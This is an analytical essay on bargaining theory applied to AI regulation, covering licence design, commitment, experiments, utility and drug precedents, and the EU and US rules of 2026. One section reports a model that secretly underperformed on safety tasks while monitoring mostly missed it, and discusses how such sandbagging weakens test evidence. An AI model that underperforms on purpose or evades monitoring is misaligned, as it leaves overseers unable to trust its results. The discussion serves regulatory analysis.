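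A small trial may also take a long time to reveal anything. With 5% of users, the risky model in the incident example would cause 0.3 incidents a year and the safe one 0.1, so a quarter without incidents would be only 1.05 times as likely with the safe model as with the risky one. Users who look for faults would produce evidence faster. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026, under the name Project Glasswing, as an example of a company choosing this kind of trial itself.

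### Tests that keep risky developers away

A test can also screen developers before any of them takes it, by making risky ones expect to lose from applying. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, a developer pays an entry fee for a licence whose value depends on later evidence about its system. The regulator sets the terms so that a non-compliant developer expects to get back no more than the fee, while a compliant one expects a profit. Developers then sort themselves by choosing whether to apply, so the regulator doesn't have to ask what they know.

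Given the incident figures, a licence that pays only after a clean first quarter could screen out risky developers. Suppose the fee is 10 and the licence pays 43 if the model has a clean quarter, and nothing otherwise. A risky developer has a 23% chance of a clean quarter, so it expects 9.8 and stays out. A safe one expects 26.3 and applies. If the licence depended on a single clean week, it could pay only about 11.2 without attracting risky developers. A safe developer would then expect 10.8, just 0.8 more than the fee, and even small additional costs could keep it away.

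Weekly monitoring need not have this drawback. The paper includes a licence that accumulates evidence. In the example, its value would start at the fee, rise by 8% after each clean week and fall by almost two thirds after a week with one incident. A risky developer's expected return would never exceed the fee, while a safe developer's would grow up to a cap set by the regulator. An experiment tested this with image classifiers for distinguishing land birds from water birds, using a fee of 15 and a cap of 250. The compliant model's licence reached the cap, while the licence of a model that relied too heavily on the pictures' backgrounds never recovered the fee.

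The paper's main theorem shows that, with this method, a regulator can exclude every non-compliant developer and retain every compliant one only if any random mixture of non-compliant systems also counts as non-compliant. (The set of non-compliant results must also include its boundary.) Ordinary checklists often fail this condition. Suppose a system may give harmful answers to at most 10% of questions on each of two topics. One model has rates of 12% and 0%, and another has 0% and 12%. Both fail, but a developer that sends each question to one of them at random gets 6% on both topics and passes. The regulator can prohibit such mixtures, but this would exclude some honest developers. Alternatively, it can limit a weighted average of the two rates.

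This scheme needs more commitment from the regulator than the two-stage rule does. About 39% of safe models have an incident in their first quarter and would lose the quarterly licence through bad luck. If the scheme works, only safe developers have applied, so the regulator knows that these models are safe and has good reason to let them keep their licences. Once risky developers expect this leniency, they will apply too.

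### How far can a regulator trust the tests?

The calculations above assume that the evidence is honest, if noisy, which is a strong assumption for the AI models of late 2026. In November, OpenAI reported that one of its models had performed below its ability on some safety research tasks without disclosing this, and that the company's monitoring had mostly missed it. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

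Hidden underperformance makes a good test result weaker evidence of safety. Suppose safe models always pass an evaluation and 10% of dangerous ones also pass. A safe model is then 10 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. If hidden underperformance raises the dangerous models' pass rate to 50%, a safe model is only twice as likely to pass.

Thirteen clean weeks were as informative as a clean quarter because each week gave the risky model a new chance to cause an incident. Repeating a test may not help in the same way. If a dangerous model passes an evaluation because of a blind spot in the test, it will probably pass again next week for the same reason. Thirteen passes could then be little more informative than one, and a regulator that treated them as independent would become far too confident. Different tests by different teams would come closer to independent evidence.

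Incident records have a similar weakness, because they include only what someone detects and reports. If half of all incidents went unreported for both types, a quarter with no reported incidents would favour the safe model by about 1.6 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1. If the risky developer hid four of its six incidents a year and the safe one hid none, their records would look the same, and a quarter with no reported incidents would not help the regulator tell them apart. Renewable approval already gave capable developers a reason to understate what their models can do, and relying on incident reports gives risky developers a reason to under-report.

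## What would let a regulator hold its line?

A regulator with fast, reliable evidence does not need to commit to its conditions. Other regulators have to convince developers that refusing the current conditions will not bring milder ones. Convincing them is worth up to 3 units to the regulator in the original example, where developers value approval at 10 and 4.

### A reputation for not giving way

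Developers may believe that if a regulator makes one unplanned concession, it will soon concede everything. *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly* (Ausubel and Deneckere, 1989) proves that this belief can overturn the Coase result when there is no gap, meaning that some agreements are worth almost nothing. As offers become more frequent, the proposer's equilibrium payoff can be anything from zero up to what it could get by committing.

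If developers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a regulator that can commit demands one half forever. Without commitment, it can't do exactly this, because once the upper half of developers had accepted, nobody else ever would, and the regulator would have nothing to lose by conceding. In the solution Ausubel and colleagues describe, the regulator lowers its demand very slowly on a known schedule, so that a few more developers accept at every review. If it departs from the schedule, developers expect it to soften rapidly, as in the stationary equilibrium, and it loses more from that expectation than it gains by hurrying.

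The table applies this construction to the example, with models losing value at 100% a year, and gives the demand relative to a model's remaining value.

| Review interval | Slowest credible fall in the demand, per year | Share of commitment payoff, with reputation | Share without reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 32% | 93% | 89% |
| One month | 15% | 98% | 44% |
| One day | 3% | 99.9% | 10% |

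Shorter review cycles now help the regulator, because they make the collapse it fears more severe, which makes a slower schedule credible. But the same theorem also allows equilibria in which the regulator gets almost nothing. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what developers expect, and a new agency has no record to shape those expectations.

With a gap, the threat of collapse does not stop the regulator from lowering its demand. Suppose the regulator in the 10/4 example has held out at 10 until all 70 capable developers accepted. It can now demand 4 from the 30 weaker ones and collect 120 at once. Developers could punish this only by expecting a demand of 4, which the regulator already wants to make. Capable developers foresee this, so they wait, and the earlier backward calculation applies.

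A gap may be a strong assumption for AI. If approving a model takes staff time or carries some expected harm, there will often be some developer whose model is barely worth approving. In that case there is no gap, and reputation can let the regulator hold its line.

Developers might also suspect that the agency is stubborn, but this suspicion has to be fairly strong to matter. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* cites a 2005 result by Inderst that a seller's possible stubbornness overturns Coase's prediction only if its probability is substantial. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, study talks in which either side may be inflexible but the value of agreement is known. As the chance of inflexibility goes to zero, delay disappears and the two sides' relative patience determines how they divide the gain.

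### A stream of new models

Even with a gap, a regulator has a reputation to protect if new models keep arriving. Sobel (1991), in *Durable Goods Monopoly with Entry of New Consumers*, studied a seller who meets new customers in every period. If everyone is patient enough, any positive average profit below the maximum is possible in equilibrium. But the Coase result still holds in stationary equilibria.

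Suppose ten new models arrive each year, seven from capable developers and three from weaker ones. A regulator that always demands 10 collects 70 a year. If it ever gave way and developers came to expect 4, it would collect about 40 a year. It might still give way to clear the backlog of weaker models, each of which would bring in 4 if new and less as it ages. At a decay rate of 100% a year, this backlog is never worth more than 12, because models lose value while they wait. The regulator would therefore gain at most 12 now and lose 30 a year afterwards, so only officials who looked less than about five months ahead would give way.

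Fast obsolescence therefore helps the regulator keep its reputation, because the backlog would grow by 12 every year if models kept their value. A single exceptional model could still make the regulator give way. Officials who look one year ahead would do so for a waiting model worth more than 30 to them. If the same few companies submit most of the new models, those companies also have to worry about the ratchet effect.

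A small industry can help in another way if the regulator knows how many developers of each type there are. Suppose there are seven capable developers and three weaker ones, and all but one of the capable ones have accepted 10. The regulator learns nothing from the last one's refusal, because it already knows that a capable developer remains. It can demand 4 from each of the four remaining developers and get 16, or insist on 10 until the capable one accepts and then demand 4 from the rest, which brings in 10 + 12δ. Insisting is better whenever δ is above one half, and the holdout then gains nothing by waiting.

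Economists call this the Pacman outcome, because the seller eats its way down the demand curve. Montez, in *Inefficient Sales Delays by a Durable-Good Monopoly*, shows that the same game can also have the Coase outcome, and equilibria in which high-value buyers each wait for another to buy first. The argument also requires an exact count of capable developers. If there might be six instead of seven, a refusal again suggests that the holdout is weak.

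### Laws that slow the regulator down

A statute could bar the agency from making a developer a new offer within a set time of the last one. In the 10/4 example, lengthening the interval from 30 days to a year raises the regulator's average payoff from 4.30 to 5.90, which recovers more than half of what it loses by being unable to commit. But weaker developers then wait a year instead of 60 days, and the combined payoff to the regulator and developers falls from 7.86 to 7.44.

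The agency could revise its general standards weekly and still make a developer that refuses its conditions wait a year for another offer, by barring early resubmission. The length of that wait is what matters to the developer. But a developer could get around the bar by not applying until the standards had softened, or by presenting a slightly altered model as a new one. To prevent this, the waiting period would have to start when the developer finished the model, and the law would need a workable definition of a new model.

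Both sides will also want to waive the bar. Once a developer has refused a demand of 7.79 under yearly review, the regulator knows that the developer is weak, and both would rather agree on 4 today than in a year. A contract clause is poor protection against this. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2025) note in *Mediated Renegotiation* that courts generally refuse to enforce promises not to renegotiate, and they quote Justice Cardozo's 1919 judgment: "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." The parties cannot waive a statute by agreement unless it lets the agency grant exemptions.

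Closing the talks can help the regulator even if the developer decides for how long. Ausubel and colleagues describe a model by Admati and Perry in which the two sides take turns making offers, and a party that refuses one can cut off all communication for a period it chooses. If capable developers are common enough, a weaker one shows that it is weaker by staying silent. If the capable developer's value is 10, the weaker one's is 4, and offers are very frequent, the capable developer accepts 5 at once, while the weaker one stays silent for about five and a half months and then accepts 2. The regulator averages about 3.9, compared with about 2 if nobody can close the talks. This equilibrium holds only if the two sides cannot end the silence early, although both would gain by doing so.

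The strongest legal rule fixes the standard itself, which on paper fully commits the regulator. But a regulator that cannot change a standard can still soften it by not enforcing it, so developers will look at its enforcement record as well as the law.

### Contracts and auditors that keep secrets

The contract that Brzustowski and colleagues designed keeps the developer's report of its type secret from the regulator, which can still scrap the contract at any review. Under their formulas, a developer in the 10/4 example that reports being capable has an 85% chance of immediate approval, at a strictness of 4.92. All other developers enter a lottery that approves a small share of them at each review, at a strictness equal to their reported value, 10 or 4. The average wait is between four and five months.

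A capable developer does equally well by reporting honestly or by posing as weak and waiting for approval at 4. After the opening round, 26% of the remaining developers are capable. A firm demand of 10 becomes worthwhile only at 40%, so the best replacement for the existing contract would be to demand 4 from everyone. The existing contract is slower but brings in just as much, because it collects 10 from the hidden capable developers. The regulator keeps it because without it, the regulator couldn't tell which developers those were.

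The regulator's average payoff is about 4.55, no matter how frequent the reviews are. This gain is less than a fifth of what full commitment adds, but Brzustowski and colleagues found a contract that does better. The contract has to retain the report from one review to the next. In Doval and Skreta's model, contracts last only one period, and the Coase result holds.

An independent auditor could replace the contract. The auditor would have to withhold the developer's report from the regulator until the terms were final, even if the regulator dismissed the auditor before then. Until the terms were final, the regulator could learn only whether the developer had been approved. Brzustowski and colleagues suggest a technical safeguard in which the developer encrypts its report and keeps the key.

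Such secrecy might be acceptable if it covered only the developer's expected profit from a launch. But the most profitable model may also be the most dangerous, and few governments would let an auditor conceal the danger for months. The auditor could disclose hazards at once and withhold only commercial information, but this would preserve the regulator's leverage only if the hazards revealed little about the model's commercial value. Approval by lottery would be another obstacle, since agencies normally have to give reasons for treating similar applicants differently.

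Attar and colleagues use a mediator to protect an agreement that both sides would later want to change. In their model, a contract encourages unobserved effort by exposing the person making the effort to risk. Once the effort is over, both sides would gain by removing the risk, but a person who expects this has less reason to make the effort. A developer whose licence fee depends on its later safety record could be in a similar position.

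Under Attar and colleagues' scheme, the developer tells the mediator privately when the regulator proposes new terms. The mediator then tosses a coin to make the existing terms either better or worse for the developer, and tells only the developer the result. Suppose the existing terms are worth 5 to the developer and the regulator offers replacements worth 5.5. The coin changes the existing terms to 7 or 3. The developer keeps the 7 if it wins the toss and takes the 5.5 if it loses, which gives it 6.25 on average. Renegotiating would now leave the regulator worse off, so it doesn't try. Attar and colleagues prove that the original agreement then survives in every equilibrium. An auditor acting as the mediator would have to keep both the developer's message and the result of the toss secret.

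### Can a regulator bundle its approvals?

*More Goods Means More Commitment* (Whitmeyer, 2026) considers a seller with many goods and one buyer, whose values for the goods are independent. The seller can predict the buyer's total value much better than the value of any single good. In an AI version, one developer might seek approval for 100 separate models or uses, each worth 10 with probability 70% and 4 otherwise. Their total value averages 820, with a standard deviation of only about 27.

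Suppose the developer expects separate negotiations under 30-day review, which would give the regulator 4.30 per approval and the developer 3.56. If the regulator instead offers all the approvals together today, the developer's alternative is to start those negotiations a month later. It would therefore accept a strictness of up to 8.2 − 0.921 × 3.56, or about 4.92 per approval. Since the regulator can always make this offer, the developer cannot expect to settle at 4.30. Repeating the argument from 4.92 raises the figure again, and with enough approvals the regulator's payoff moves towards the full 8.2.

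A regulator needs a great many approvals to hold its line. Whitmeyer's formula guarantees it a payoff of at least 7 per approval, the same as from a binding final demand, if there are about 370 approvals under yearly review, 2,900 under 30-day review or 85,000 under daily review. These figures come from a worst-case bound, so fewer approvals may be enough in practice. But Whitmeyer proves that for any fixed number of approvals, the regulator's payoff falls back to 4 as offers become frequent enough.

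Another difficulty is that a company's models may not be independent of one another. If they are all capable or all weak, bundling 100 of them is the same as negotiating over one model worth 100 times as much, and the regulator gains nothing. Bundling different uses of a model might work better, because a developer may have a strong market in medicine and a weak one in law.

Bundling conditions could help for a similar reason. If the costs of an audit, a reporting duty and a security upgrade vary independently between developers, the regulator can predict the cost of the whole package more accurately than the cost of each part. It still wouldn't know how much deployment was worth to the developer. The costs may also not be independent, because a cash-rich company may find every condition easier to bear.

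A safety regulator has its own reason to be wary of bundles. Whitmeyer's seller loses nothing by handing over any of the goods, but a regulator might have to approve one dangerous use to reach agreement on 99 safe ones.

### What rigidity costs

A regulator that cannot soften its conditions may be unable to respond when it learns they are wrong. *Can Blockchain Solve the Holdup Problem in Contracts* argues that automated contracts can make renegotiation impossible. Köksal and Sarel (2024) warn in *The Smart Contracts Trilemma* that mistakes in such contracts may then persist indefinitely. Many people who could have used these contracts to bind themselves completely have chosen not to. Brzustowski and colleagues cite a count in which 12 of the 15 most popular decentralised finance protocols kept an administrator's key. They list software bugs, new kinds of attack and regulatory risk among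 the reasons for keeping such control.

This objection is especially serious for AI, where a quick, conclusive test can be worth more to a regulator than commitment. Being unable to tighten conditions can do even more harm than being unable to soften them. Suppose a law fixes the conditions for a model's whole life, and new evidence might reveal a harm of 50 units per approved model that stricter conditions would have prevented. If commitment adds 3 units and 70% of models are approved, the law is worthwhile only when the chance of such evidence is below about 9%.

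A law can treat a concession prompted by evidence differently from one prompted by a developer's refusal. Suppose the regulator will lower its demand from 10 to 4 only if researchers prove that a new safeguard works. If that proof takes ten years on average, a capable developer will still accept 9.45 today, and the regulator averages 6.73. If it takes one year on average, those figures fall to 7 and 5.50. The regulator therefore keeps most of its leverage as long as developers think the concession is unlikely to come soon.

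An equal-treatment rule could enforce this distinction without anyone having to judge the regulator's motives. Any concession to a new applicant would also apply to developers that had already accepted stricter terms. Suppose 70 capable developers have accepted a demand of 10 and 30 weaker ones are holding out. If the regulator lowered its demand to 4 for everyone, it would gain 120 from the holdouts and lose 420 from the others, so it would keep the demand at 10. A capable developer also has no reason to wait, because it would receive any later concession anyway. But if evidence shows that a condition is useless, the regulator loses nothing by dropping it for everyone. The rule works for continuing duties such as monitoring but not for launch delays, because the regulator cannot give back a delay that a developer has already served.

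Another design lets the agency tighten conditions at any time but requires a legislature or an independent board to approve any loosening. The agency can still respond to danger. The approval requirement would also have to cover removing conditions the agency had added earlier, or the agency could impose extra conditions just to bargain them away. Developers might disclose less, since a report that turned out to be a false alarm could leave them with stricter conditions permanently.

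Suppose a developer finds signs of a hazard, and reporting them would bring conditions that cost it 3 over the model's life. Half of such reports prove to be false alarms within three months. Reporting costs the developer 3 if the agency cannot remove the conditions, but about 1.83 on average, at a decay rate of 100% a year, if they lapse once tests rule out the hazard. An expected penalty of 2 for concealment would be enough to make the developer report if the conditions could lapse, but not if they were permanent. The agency could therefore attach an expiry date to each emergency condition and renew it only if an outside test still found the hazard. A developer's refusal would not affect that test, so it would gain nothing by holding out.

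## Do experiments and older regulators bear the theory out?

In the theory, a regulator loses leverage because developers work out several rounds ahead that it will soften its demands. Economists have tested whether people reason this way, mostly by having students bargain over small sums. Regulators of utilities and medicines provide less direct evidence, because some have changed how often they review prices or how fast they must decide.

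### Sellers who asked for more when they should have asked for less

Rapoport, Erev and Zwick (1995) tested almost exactly the earlier example with evenly spread values in *An Experimental Study of Buyer-Seller Negotiation with One-Sided Incomplete Information*. Forty-eight students took turns as seller and buyer. The buyer drew a card showing what the good was worth to them, from $0 to $100, and the seller named one price after another until the buyer accepted. The discount factor was 1/3, 2/3 or 0.9. For an AI model that loses value at 100% a year, those correspond to reviews every 13 months, five months and five and a half weeks.

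Sixteen of the students came back for two more sessions, so the table also shows what experienced sellers did.

| Discount factor | Opening price in theory | First session | Third session | Seller's average profit in theory | First session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 44.9 | 45.8 | 38.2 | 22.5 | 25.0 |
| 2/3 | 36.6 | 52.1 | 47.1 | 18.4 | 25.4 |
| 0.9 | 24.0 | 60.9 | 55.3 | 12.2 | 25.5 |

Opening prices rose with patience, as measured by the discount factor, although the theory predicted they would fall by almost half. Sellers did not get closer to the prediction with experience. In the first session, two of the 48 sellers ordered their opening prices as predicted, and in the third session none of the 16 did. Sellers earned about 25 at every discount factor, which is what a seller could expect to earn by committing to a price of 50.

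The sellers earned that much because buyers accepted too early. Most buyers took the first or second price that was no higher than their valuation. In 44 of the third-session games with a discount factor of 0.9, the buyer would have done best to wait for the sixth offer, given how sellers actually cut their prices. On average, these buyers accepted after about two refusals. High-value buyers therefore paid more than low-value ones, even among those who should all have paid the same opening price. The sellers kept both kinds of screening power, since they got more from the buyers who could pay more and could tell roughly which buyers those were.

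Two other experiments found similar failures. *On Durable Goods Monopolies* (Güth, Ockenfels and Ritzberger, 1995) had one seller face ten buyers for two or three rounds in a classroom. Untrained sellers charged far more than predicted. Training in the theory brought prices closer to the predicted level, but prices still did not respond to the discount factor as predicted. *Durable-Goods Monopoly* (Reynolds, 2000) kept the discount factor fixed and compared games of one, two and six rounds. Opening prices rose with the number of rounds instead of falling, although they stayed below the best price for a seller who can make only one offer. Buyers often held out for a lower price, so it was the sellers who failed to anticipate the effect of repeated offers.

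Sellers do not always earn more by opening with a high demand. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, buyers' values ranged from 50 to 400, and talks had an 80% chance of continuing after each refusal. When buyers had no outside option, sellers opened at 237 on average, whereas the theory predicts 122, or 200 for a seller able to commit. Buyers refused 87% of these opening offers, and nearly half of all talks ended without a sale. Sellers made 78 on average, close to the predicted 76 and well below the 114 available with commitment. A regulator that behaved like this would look tough, but it would keep many models off the market and gain no more from its demands than the Coase argument implies.

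### Experiments that come closer

In *Durable Goods, Coasian Dynamics, and Uncertainty*, Cason and Sharma (2001) had one seller face two buyers, usually one who valued the good at 54 and one at 18. In one version everyone knew there was one buyer of each kind, and in the other this was only the most likely case. After each round, the chance of another was 60%, 75% or 90%, depending on the session.

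Median opening prices in both versions were close to the Coase prediction and well below the monopoly price, even though a seller who knows the exact mix could in principle insist on a high price until the high-value buyer gives in (the Pacman outcome described earlier). *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning and Kloosterman, 2017) reports that opening prices were also lower when the talks were more likely to continue, but only in the version with a known mix. The low prices are a bad sign for a regulator that hopes to get a handful of well-known AI developers to give in one at a time. The talks also lasted longer than predicted because buyers held out more.

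Fanning and Kloosterman argue that a second hidden fact, how much each person cares about fairness, spoiled most earlier tests. A seller who would hate to sell cheaply to a high-value buyer can resist cutting the price, and a seller who cares only about money can pretend to feel the same. So they designed an experiment in which the attitude to fairness was itself the hidden type.

In one experiment, 236 students played one of two versions of a bargaining game in which a proposer offers to divide 100 chips with a responder. In one version, the proposer keeps making offers until the responder accepts, with a discount factor of 0.95. In the other, the proposer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Some responders might never accept less than an equal share of the money. If so, patient responders who care only about money can imitate them when offers are repeated, and the proposer should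 offer a nearly equal split at once.

The most informative comparison comes from games in which each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the other player, so splitting the money equally meant giving away 75 chips. The table covers the second half of each session.

| | Single offer | Repeated offers |
|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer (chips) | 55 | 70 |
| Least the responder would accept at first (chips) | 36 | 72 |
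| Proposer's average payoff | 100 | 72 |
| Responder's average payoff | 47 | 71 |

Being able to make another offer reduced proposers' payoff by more than a quarter. About three quarters of the deals in the repeated game were for exactly 75 chips. The students had to learn this, since proposers in the repeated game offered only 47 chips on average in their first match. When chips were worth the same to both sides, allowing repeated offers did not change the opening offer, because proposers already offered nearly half when they had only one chance.

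Fanning and Kloosterman's experiment is the best laboratory evidence that a proposer loses by being free to try again. It is weaker evidence about review cycles, because they compared one offer with an unlimited series and did not vary the time between offers. An equal split is also easy for both sides to guess, whereas a developer and a regulator would find it much harder to guess the strictest conditions the least eager developer would accept.

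None of these experiments used a discount factor as high as weekly or daily review would imply. At a decay rate of 100% a year, a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a review every 19 days.

The theory's account of unequal patience has some experimental support. EconPort's *Experiments on Durable Good Monopoly* describes a two-round experiment by Güth, Kröger and Normann in which each side privately knew its own discount factor. Prices depended on which side was less patient, mostly as predicted.

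### Would a company and an agency make the same mistakes?

Fairness doesn't explain all the gaps between prediction and behavior. Cason and Reynolds (2005), in *Bounded rationality in laboratory bargaining with asymmetric information*, simplified the game to ten possible prices, two types of buyer and at most two rounds. They varied the chance of a second round between 0% and 90%. The predicted opening price went from 50 to 40 to 30 and back up to 50, but the 131 students' average prices stayed between about 23 and 33. A standard model of fairness, fitted to other games, implied that 70% of high-value buyers would refuse a single offer of 45 or 50, but only 29% did.

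The results fit better with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, mostly ones that lose them little. When there was no second round, sellers who asked 50 earned an average of 15.9 in the later periods, and those who asked 15 earned 13.6. Both prices were common, which makes sense if sellers could hardly tell which earned more.

A large AI company should be less prone to mistakes of this kind. If a launch is worth $1 billion and its value decays at 100% a year, each day of delay costs about $2.7 million, so the company can afford to have people study how the agency has responded to past refusals. It would be unlikely to accept the first tolerable offer out of habit, as many of the student buyers did, though a small startup with no policy staff might. Experience does not reliably correct such habits, as the returning sellers in Rapoport and colleagues'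 experiment showed, and a company that negotiates two or three times a year gets less practice than they did.

Doubt about how the other side thinks seems more likely to carry over to regulation. Chang and colleagues ran a version with a single offer in which buyers could take an outside option worth 50. Sellers asked 167 on average, close to the best price of 175, and buyers accepted almost whenever doing so earned them more. So the students could set a sensible price, and buyers did not refuse good offers out of spite. The students went wrong when they had to predict each other's later moves. Sellers were unsure which buyers would remain and cut their prices too far after a refusal, which gave buyers a reason to refuse. A developer has the same difficulty predicting an agency whose next offer may depend on an election or an internal dispute.

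Fairness could make an agency more stubborn than the theory implies. Officials may feel they cannot offer lenient terms to a company that held out when its competitors have accepted strict ones. This would work like the equal-treatment rule discussed earlier, without a law behind it, but only if developers believed that officials felt that way.

Experiments also cast doubt on how well a regulator would use the power to commit. In *Dynamic Pricing Experiment*, Buehler, Epper and colleagues (2024) let only some sellers commit to future prices. Average prices were close to the theory's predictions, but the ability to commit made little difference. Sellers who could commit left buyers with large gains and often chose prices that changed over time, or even went up and down, when the best plan was to hold one price. An agency with statutory power to fix its terms might likewise commit to the wrong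 ones.

### When a price review comes early

Utility regulators have much longer experience with review cycles. A utility's prices stay the same between reviews even if its costs fall, a delay economists call *regulatory lag*. The lag rewards efficiency. Suppose a utility can spend 30 once to save 10 a year. If it does so just after a review and the next one is five years away, it keeps savings of 50 and comes out ahead. Under yearly review it would keep only 10, so it doesn't spend the 30.

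Britain built this idea into the price caps it used for privatised utilities from 1984. A cap let a company raise its prices by the rate of inflation minus a fixed percentage until the next review, usually four or five years later. The regulator was supposed to leave the cap unchanged between reviews.

The electricity regulator, Stephen Littlechild, broke with that practice in 1995. In August 1994 he had told the regional distribution companies to cut their charges by 11% to 17% in April 1995, and then by 2% a year after inflation. That winter one of them, Northern Electric, fought off a takeover bid by promising its shareholders a very large payout, which showed how much money the company could spare. In March, weeks before the new caps took effect, Littlechild announced that he would review them. In July he added a further cut of 10% to 13% for 1996 and raised the yearly reduction to 3%.

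The Northern Electric case is very close to the ratchet effect. The company needed to impress its investors, so it revealed that it could bear stricter terms, and the regulator then imposed them on the whole industry. The case also shows that a review period set by the regulator is a weak commitment if the public can see that companies are making large profits under it.

Companies also respond to reviews they know are coming. Di Tella and Dyck (2008), in *Cost Reductions, Cost Padding, and Stock Market Prices*, studied electricity distributors in Chile, where the government resets prices every four years. They found that costs fell under the price cap, but they also found signs that companies inflated costs around the reviews. More frequent reviews would give companies more occasions to do this and less time to profit from real savings.

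Longer cycles have a drawback too. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, lengthened its price controls for energy networks from five years to eight in 2013. It returned to five years for the controls that began in 2021, after many companies had earned more than Ofgem expected. Forecasting an electricity network's costs eight years ahead is hard, and forecasting what an AI model will be able to do is much harder.

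Price caps are evidence about temporary approval, where the regulator can tighten terms at each review. They provide little evidence about developers that hold out for a better offer, because a distribution company cannot keep its network switched off until the regulator loosens the cap. In Britain a company could reject the proposed terms, but the competition authority then decided the dispute, which is much closer to a fixed last round than to an endless series of offers.

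### Deadlines for drug approval

A drug company must keep its product off the market until the regulator approves it. In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency agreed to decide on most standard applications within 12 months, later shortened to ten, and on priority ones within six. Review times roughly halved over the following decade.

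The deadlines also changed when the agency made its decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months had about 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn over safety, compared with drugs approved at other times. This estimate is very uncertain because few drugs are withdrawn, and the data were compatible with anything from 1.3 to 28 times. The odds of a later warning of the most serious kind were about 4.4 times as high.

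FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that correcting them left the differences statistically insignificant. Later work supports the original finding, though with a smaller effect. Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs and biological products approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had about 1.9 times as many safety events, such as withdrawals and new warnings. Part of the difference may arise because difficult applications take longest and so are still open near the deadline. Even so, giving an AI agency a short deadline without enough staff to meet it would be unwise.

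The FDA's deadlines shortened how long a company waits for a decision. They did not shorten the interval between offers, which determines how soon a company can get a different answer after a refusal. The agency can meet a deadline by refusing approval, and a missed deadline does not approve the drug automatically, so the deadline itself gives a company no reason to hold out.

The second wait is often long. Sacks and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, examined 302 applications for new drugs submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them on the first attempt. It approved another 71 after at least one resubmission, a median of 435 days after the first refusal. An AI model that lost value at a continuous rate of 100% a year would lose about 70% of its value in that time, so few developers would risk a refusal in the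 hope of milder terms.

These 71 approvals don't show that the agency gave way, because a company that resubmits normally has to answer the FDA's objections, for example with a new trial, a different dose or a narrower use. The agency's second decision then depends on new evidence, whereas in the Coase argument a refusal alone softens the terms. The drug company also drafts the application and the FDA responds, so the side with the private information makes most of the proposals.

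Drug approval does involve a hidden danger, though the FDA reduces the company's information advantage by requiring its trial data. The laboratory games involved no hidden danger, because values in them were always private. They therefore cannot show whether proposers would hold out for a year when the eager developers have the dangerous models, or hold firm indefinitely when the reluctant developers have them. Economists could test both predictions with a small change to the existing designs, charging the proposer a penalty whenever it makes a deal with a dangerous type.

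## Which of these situations do the AI rules of 2026 resemble?

In the bargaining models, a developer usually cannot deploy until it accepts one of the regulator's offers. Few of the AI rules of 2026 work this way. Most let a developer release a model without approval, as long as it publishes or reports certain information. The closest match is a dispute in June 2026, when the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and then softened its terms twice in 18 days.

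### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The heaviest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must notify the Commission, test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to release them.

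Most large developers have chosen to meet these duties by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code writes its own safety framework, reassesses it every year, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. It normally updates the reports on its most capable models every six months. The developer therefore proposes the terms and officials respond, which reverses the roles in the Coase game.

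Signing is optional, so the code works a little like a menu. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies, and it can expect more requests for information. These choices reveal less about the developers than choices from a well-designed menu would, because Meta cited legal uncertainty, and a developer with a safe model could have refused for the same reason.

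If the AI Office's evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can demand safeguards or restrict the model. It can first open a dialogue in which the developer offers commitments, and then make those commitments binding. The model normally stays on sale during the talks, so the developer loses little by drawing them out. This resembles the case in which a developer can deploy fully while it negotiates, and neither refusals nor the review interval make any difference.

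The pressure comes instead from fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million. At a decay rate of 100% a year, delaying a $1 billion launch by 130 days would cost the company about as much.

The Act also restricts repeat requests. If the Commission has, on its own initiative, designated a model as a systemic risk, the developer must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons, so a concession depends on evidence rather than persistence. Other parts of the Act have been easier to reopen. In November 2025, less than a year before the rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply, the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. Companies can therefore have some reason to wait for milder terms even when the terms are in a statute.

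### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and publish a report with each new frontier model, but no official approves the framework or the release.

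The developer thus chooses its own terms, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking them. This gives the developer a reason to promise little, because a strict framework creates more promises to break and shows lawmakers how much the company can bear, which is the ratchet effect again. Customers and employees may push it to promise more. The fine is small, since a developer with a $1 billion launch would lose as much from a delay of about nine hours.

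California still learns things that a bargaining regulator would not. Large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. Without this requirement, a developer could easily hide the abilities of models it never sells. However, developers write these summaries themselves.

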